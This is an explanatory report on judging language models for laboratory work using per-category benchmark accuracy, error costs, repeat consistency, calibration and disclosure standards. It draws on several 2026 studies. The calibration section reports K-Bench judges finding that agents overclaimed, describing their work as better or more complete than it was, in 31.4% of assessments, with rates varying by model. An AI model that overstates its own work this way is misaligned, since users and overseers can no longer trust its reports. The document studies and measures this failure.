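### From a breakdown to a decision

A laboratory can work through the decision in six steps:

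1. List the requests that staff intend to send, noting the subject, the kind of task, the form of the answer and any attached files. A log of real requests is better than memory.
2. Sort a random sample of requests into categories to estimate the use shares. With 200 requests, the margin of error on a share of 25% is about 6 points either way.
3. Match each group of requests to a benchmark category that tests the same work. A shared subject name isn't enough, because a category called "analytical chemistry" may contain almost nothing on titration.
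4. Multiply each category's accuracy by its use share and add up the results to estimate accuracy in use.
5. Mark any group of requests as untested if the benchmark has no matching questions, or too few to support a conclusion.
6. Set a minimum accuracy for each category according to the cost of an error, and compare the scores with it.

Suppose the invented chemistry benchmark has 1,000 questions, and a laboratory that divides its requests equally among the four subjects wants an accuracy of at least 85%. Model A's results would look like this:

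| | Use share | Correct answers | Accuracy | 95% interval | Reaches 85%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic chemistry | 25% | 665 of 700 | 95% | 93–96% | Yes |
| Inorganic chemistry | 25% | 170 of 200 | 85% | 79–89% | Only just |
| Polymers | 25% | 44 of 80 | 55% | 44–65% | No |
| Glasses | 25% | 8 of 20 | 40% | 22–61% | No |

Model A's overall accuracy of 88.7% meets the requirement. But if the laboratory requires at least 85% in each category, it can use the model for only two of the four, organic and inorganic chemistry. The model's accuracy on this laboratory's mix of requests is 68.8%, which is too low. Even the inorganic chemistry result is doubtful, because a model with a true accuracy of 80% could easily get the same score. A cautious laboratory that wanted the whole interval for a category's accuracy to be above 85% would approve the model only for organic chemistry.

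The minimum should reflect what an error costs. Suppose a correct answer saves *b* hours of work, and a wrong answer that nobody notices costs *c* hours. Using the model saves time on average if:

accuracy > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

If a correct answer saves one hour and an error wastes four, the minimum accuracy is 80%. If an error wastes 19 hours, because someone orders the wrong materials and runs a failed experiment, the minimum is 95%. A requirement of 85% makes sense when an error wastes a little under six hours.

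Checking the answers can greatly lower the minimum accuracy needed. If a chemist can check any answer in 15 minutes and always spots a mistake, a wrong answer wastes only those 15 minutes, and the model saves time at any accuracy above 25%. Model A's answers about glasses would then save 9 minutes each on average, even though most of them are wrong. But few checks are that quick and dependable, and some errors, such as bad advice about a toxic gas, do harm that can't reasonably be measured in hours.

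### Three rules for using the scores

Requiring a minimum average score, weighted by how often the team asks about each category, suits a team that sends many low-stakes requests where mistakes are about equally serious, such as sorting abstracts by topic. Such a team cares mostly about the total number of mistakes, which the weighted average predicts. But a model can meet the minimum and still do very badly in one category. If 90% of a team's requests were about organic chemistry, 5% about inorganic and 5% about glasses, Model A would get about 92% of them right but would be wrong on three in five questions about glasses.

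If errors cost more in some categories than in others, the team can use the expected cost instead. With *v* for use share, *a* for accuracy and *c* for the cost of an error in each category:

expected cost per request = Σ *v* × (1 − *a*) × *c*

If an error about glasses wastes 20 hours and any other error wastes one, glasses account for 92% of the time this team can expect to lose to errors, although they make up 5% of its requests.

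A university that offers one model to all its chemists would have more reason to set a minimum in every category, because each chemist works mainly in one area. But this rule can be too strict. Organic chemists would lose access to Model A because it is weak in polymers. A good model can also fail by chance when there are many categories. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of 20 categories, and each category has 25 questions, it has less than a 1% chance of scoring at least 85% in all of them.

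A laboratory with specialists can use the model only for approved categories and send all other requests to the specialists. In the laboratory with four equal subjects, Model A would answer the half of the requests that concern organic and inorganic chemistry, and get 90% of them right. The specialists would have to spend time answering the other half.

This arrangement works only if a person or program sorts the requests correctly. Suppose one request in ten is sorted wrongly. Out of every 100 requests, the model then receives 45 on approved subjects and 5 about polymers or glasses, and its accuracy on the requests it answers falls from 90% to about 86%. If only 20% of the laboratory's requests were on approved subjects, the model would receive 18 approved requests and 8 others at the same error rate, and its accuracy would fall to 77%. Requests on the border between categories, such as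 an organic reaction that produces a polymer, are probably the most likely to be sorted wrongly.

Changes in use can undermine all three rules. The average for the team with few questions about glasses would drop below 85% if another 13% of its requests moved from organic chemistry to glasses. Minimums for each category hold up better when the mix changes, but they don't protect against changes within a category. Organic chemists who start by asking about single reactions may move on to planning whole syntheses, especially if the early answers were good. A laboratory can guard against this by sorting a fresh sample of requests every few months and writing new test questions when the work has changed.

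### Measuring what people ask

Few organisations publish the mix of requests they send to language models. One that has is T-Tech, whose internal platform serves more than 200 applications, mostly in Russian. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, used a language model to sort the requests by type of task, and human annotators labelled some of the same requests as a check. They repeated the exercise on a separate batch from another period:

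| | First batch | Second batch | Labels that matched the annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 55.5% | 52.8% | 99.6% |
| Summarising | 8.6% | 11.4% | 97.8% |
| Extracting information | 7.7% | 10.7% | 90.6% |
| Writing content | 5.2% | 3.7% | 92.1% |
| Calling software tools | 11.8% | 11.9% | not checked |
| Other | 11.3% | 9.5% | not checked |

No category's share of requests changed by more than 3 points, and together the changes amount to moving about 6% of requests from one category to another. For a model with category accuracies as far apart as Model A's, a shift of that size could change the average accuracy by at most about 3 points. These requests come from office work at one company, and a research group that starts a new project might change its mix of requests far more quickly.

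The figures for matching labels are probably somewhat too high, because they cover only requests the annotators agreed on. Extraction had the lowest figure partly because some extraction requests are close to classification. A laboratory that allowed the model to do one task but not the other would also have trouble with these borderline requests.

A random sample is the right way to estimate use shares, but a test built from one can repeat nearly the same question many times. Most of the company's requests came from templates in which only a name or number changed, so a random sample contained many near-copies. Methods that selected for variety picked too many unusual requests. Tsymboi and colleagues grouped the requests by template and took a number from each group in proportion to the square root of its size. A template with 10,000 requests would supply ten times as many test questions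 as one with 100, instead of a hundred times as many. A laboratory could do the same, as long as it weights the average score by the true use shares.

The annotators also recorded the main fault in each of 2,500 responses. In 37.9% of them, the model had broken an instruction about the format or content of its answer, while 19% involved a lack of knowledge. A breakdown by subject could easily have hidden the fact that broken instructions were the more common problem.

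### K-Bench: requests from working scientists

K-Dense, a company that runs an AI agent for scientists, has built a test from its users' requests. An agent is a model that can use tools to carry out a task, for example by running code, searching the web and writing files. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 200 user sessions at random from about 18,000 and took the first message of each, with its attachments. They dropped 22 sessions that at least one model refused, which left 178 requests. In August 2026, nine models attempted every request once, in identical software environments.

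These requests have no answer key, so three language models scored each of the 1,602 runs from 0 to 10. The judges could open the files a run had produced, and the researchers had removed the name of the model behind it. A score of 8 meant that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, 8.04, with a 95% interval of 7.80 to 8.23, so even the best model was borderline. The average also obscures many failures. At least two of the three judges thought the user would be satisfied without any follow-up in 71% of its runs, and all three thought so in only 56%. By the same two-judge standard, none of the nine models succeeded on 22 of the 178 requests, and all nine succeeded on only six.

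The exact scores depend heavily on the judges. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the three judges, and it gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 6.40. The other two gave it 8.15 and 8.29, and both ranked it first. No human scored any of the runs, so scientists might set a different threshold for acceptable work.

Scores averaged over the nine models barely differed by subject, ranging from 5.9 to 6.1 across the four broad areas of science, though chemistry and materials had just 17 requests. Attachments mattered much more. The success rate was 50.7% for requests with no files and 23.5% for those with four or more, although attachments had little effect on the strongest models' scores. All nine models also did worse on the longest quarter of requests than on the shortest. For most of these models, a laboratory would learn more by sorting its requests by length and number of files than by subject.

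Brueckner and colleagues advise laboratories to choose between the two leading models based on which kind of failure they can least tolerate. Claude Opus 5 was usually better at using tools, and it succeeded on 14 requests where every other model failed, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 7. GPT-5.6 Sol usually scored higher for scientific accuracy and honesty, although its own votes as a judge contributed to that result.

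Because the researchers drew the requests at random, the averages reflect the mix of work that K-Dense's users send, apart from the refused requests. A laboratory with a different mix would have to reweight the averages. The test also covers only the opening message, whereas a real user could ask the agent to correct its work.

### LifeSciBench: results by type of work

OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes a benchmark of 750 tasks that 173 life scientists wrote to resemble requests to a knowledgeable colleague. Each task has its own marking scheme, with 25 criteria on average, and a model passes if it earns at least 70% of the points. The best of the five models tested in June 2026 was GPT-Rosalind, which is specialised for the life sciences. Its pass rate varied widely with the type of work, the evidence and the form of the answer:

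| | GPT-Rosalind's pass rate |
|---|---|
| **All tasks** | 36.1% |
| Scientific communication (9 tasks) | 71.1% |
| Translation (linking laboratory findings to patients) | 57.7% |
| Design, optimisation and prediction | 30.7% |
| Analysis | 30.3% |
| Text only | 45.1% |
| With attached files or web links | 28.1% |
| Numerical answers | 14.8% |
| Answers that give a sequence or structure | 24.0% |

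A group that works only on translation could expect a pass rate of about 58%, and one that designs experiments about 31%, so neither would learn much from the overall figure. The result for communication is very uncertain because it is based on nine tasks, with a 95% interval from roughly 39% to 90%. OpenAI acknowledges that strict marking may explain part of the low rate for numerical answers, but a scientist who needs an exact DNA sequence can't use one that is nearly right.

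The model with the highest average score did not score highest on every task. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third by average score but had the top score outright on 214 of the 750 tasks. It tended to outscore the other models on some of the difficult tasks with exact outputs. All the models failed the same 171 tasks (22.8%), so choosing the best model for each task would still leave those unsolved.

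Independent reviewers overwhelmingly agreed that the tasks were realistic. The benchmark's makers based the types of work on a survey of practising scientists, but the number of tasks of each type doesn't reflect how often scientists ask models for that work. Communication makes up 1.2% of the benchmark but probably a much larger share of most scientists' requests. The models tested are several months old, and newer ones probably do better.

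### Getting the same kind of question right every time

A category accuracy of 95% doesn't show whether a model fails at random on one attempt in twenty or fails every time on one question in twenty. The difference matters to a laboratory that runs the same analysis every week.

Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's test of easy tasks, measures repeated success directly. It has 136 families of four similar prompts, and each model answered every prompt six times. In the strictest measure, a model succeeds on a family only if all 16 answers, four to each prompt, are correct. Kelly and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single answers and 92.4% on the strictest measure, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%.

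If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time. It did much better because its errors tended to recur on the same prompts. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time. A user can catch an occasional error by asking again and comparing the answers, but that won't expose a mistake the model always makes.

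Repeated testing also made differences between areas easier to see. By the strict measure, Gemini 4 Carbon succeeded on 97.5% of the families about mathematics and following procedures, but only 69.9% of those about vision. The researchers chose prompts that some models had failed, and none of the tasks require scientific training, so these rates don't predict how often a model would fail in a laboratory.

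### Calibration within categories

Errors do less harm if the model flags doubtful answers. In Humanity's First Exam, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the prompts they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers didn't count how often the models hedged when they were right, so a hedge might not be a useful warning.

*Calibration* is the degree to which a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. To measure this, a tester groups the answers by stated confidence and compares each group's accuracy with its average confidence. With *n* answers in a group and *N* in total, a common summary is:

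calibration error = Σ (*n* ÷ *N*) × |accuracy − average confidence|

A low calibration error over a whole benchmark can hide large calibration errors within categories. Suppose Model A stated a confidence of 69% for every answer. It gets 68.8% of the four-subject laboratory's requests right, so it would seem almost perfectly calibrated. But its confidence would be 26 points too low in organic chemistry and 29 points too high in glasses, so a glass chemist would trust it far too much.

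The example also shows that calibration alone isn't enough, because if a model gives every answer the same confidence, users can't use its confidence ratings to pick out the wrong ones. A laboratory that plans to act only on answers with at least 90% confidence should check, in each category, how many answers reach that level and how many of those are right. This check requires many questions. If 20 of a category's 60 answers reach the threshold and all 20 are correct, the result supports only the claim that accuracy is at least 86%. The check is still worth doing, given how uninformative some models' confidence ratings were on ChemBench.

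For an agent, the equivalent failure is to describe its work as better or more complete than it is. The judges in K-Bench reported this overclaiming in 31.4% of their assessments, more often than any other fault. The rate ranged from 6.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 68.2% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the quality of the work did not fully explain the differences. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna had similar average scores, 7.61 and 7.46, but the judges reported overclaiming in 32.6% of assessments for Opus and 9.7% for Luna. GPT-5.6 models had the two lowest rates, but one of their judges was either the model being assessed or another GPT-5.6 model, so the true gap may be smaller.

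### What a report should disclose

A laboratory can follow these steps only if testers publish enough detail. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks and checked what information accompanied each score. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers could seldom compare a developer's figure with an independent one.

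The Evaluation Cards system links each headline score to the exact test behind it. It records the benchmark family, any collection the result belongs to, the benchmark, the part of the benchmark and the scoring rule. In one example, it traces the claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH to an "advanced-math" part of a version called MATH-500, in results from Artificial Analysis. Someone who saw only the headline might have assumed that the score covered all of MATH.

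A card that records the part of the benchmark has a natural place for category results. To make a decision of the kind described here, a laboratory would want a report to include:

- the number of questions, the number of correct answers and a 95% interval for each category;
- the rules for sorting questions into categories, and whether a question can count in more than one;
- refusals, listed separately from wrong answers;
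- parts of the field with no questions or very few, and known errors in the answer key;
- the model version, the settings, the number of attempts and the method of marking;
- calibration in each category, if the model states its confidence.

The counts matter most, because readers can use them to calculate accuracies and intervals and to apply their own use shares. They also help readers judge whether two published scores really differ. Evaluation Cards flags results from different testers that differ by more than 5%, without accounting for sample size. In GPQA Diamond's small biology category, a single answer changes the score by 5.3 points, which is enough to trigger the warning.
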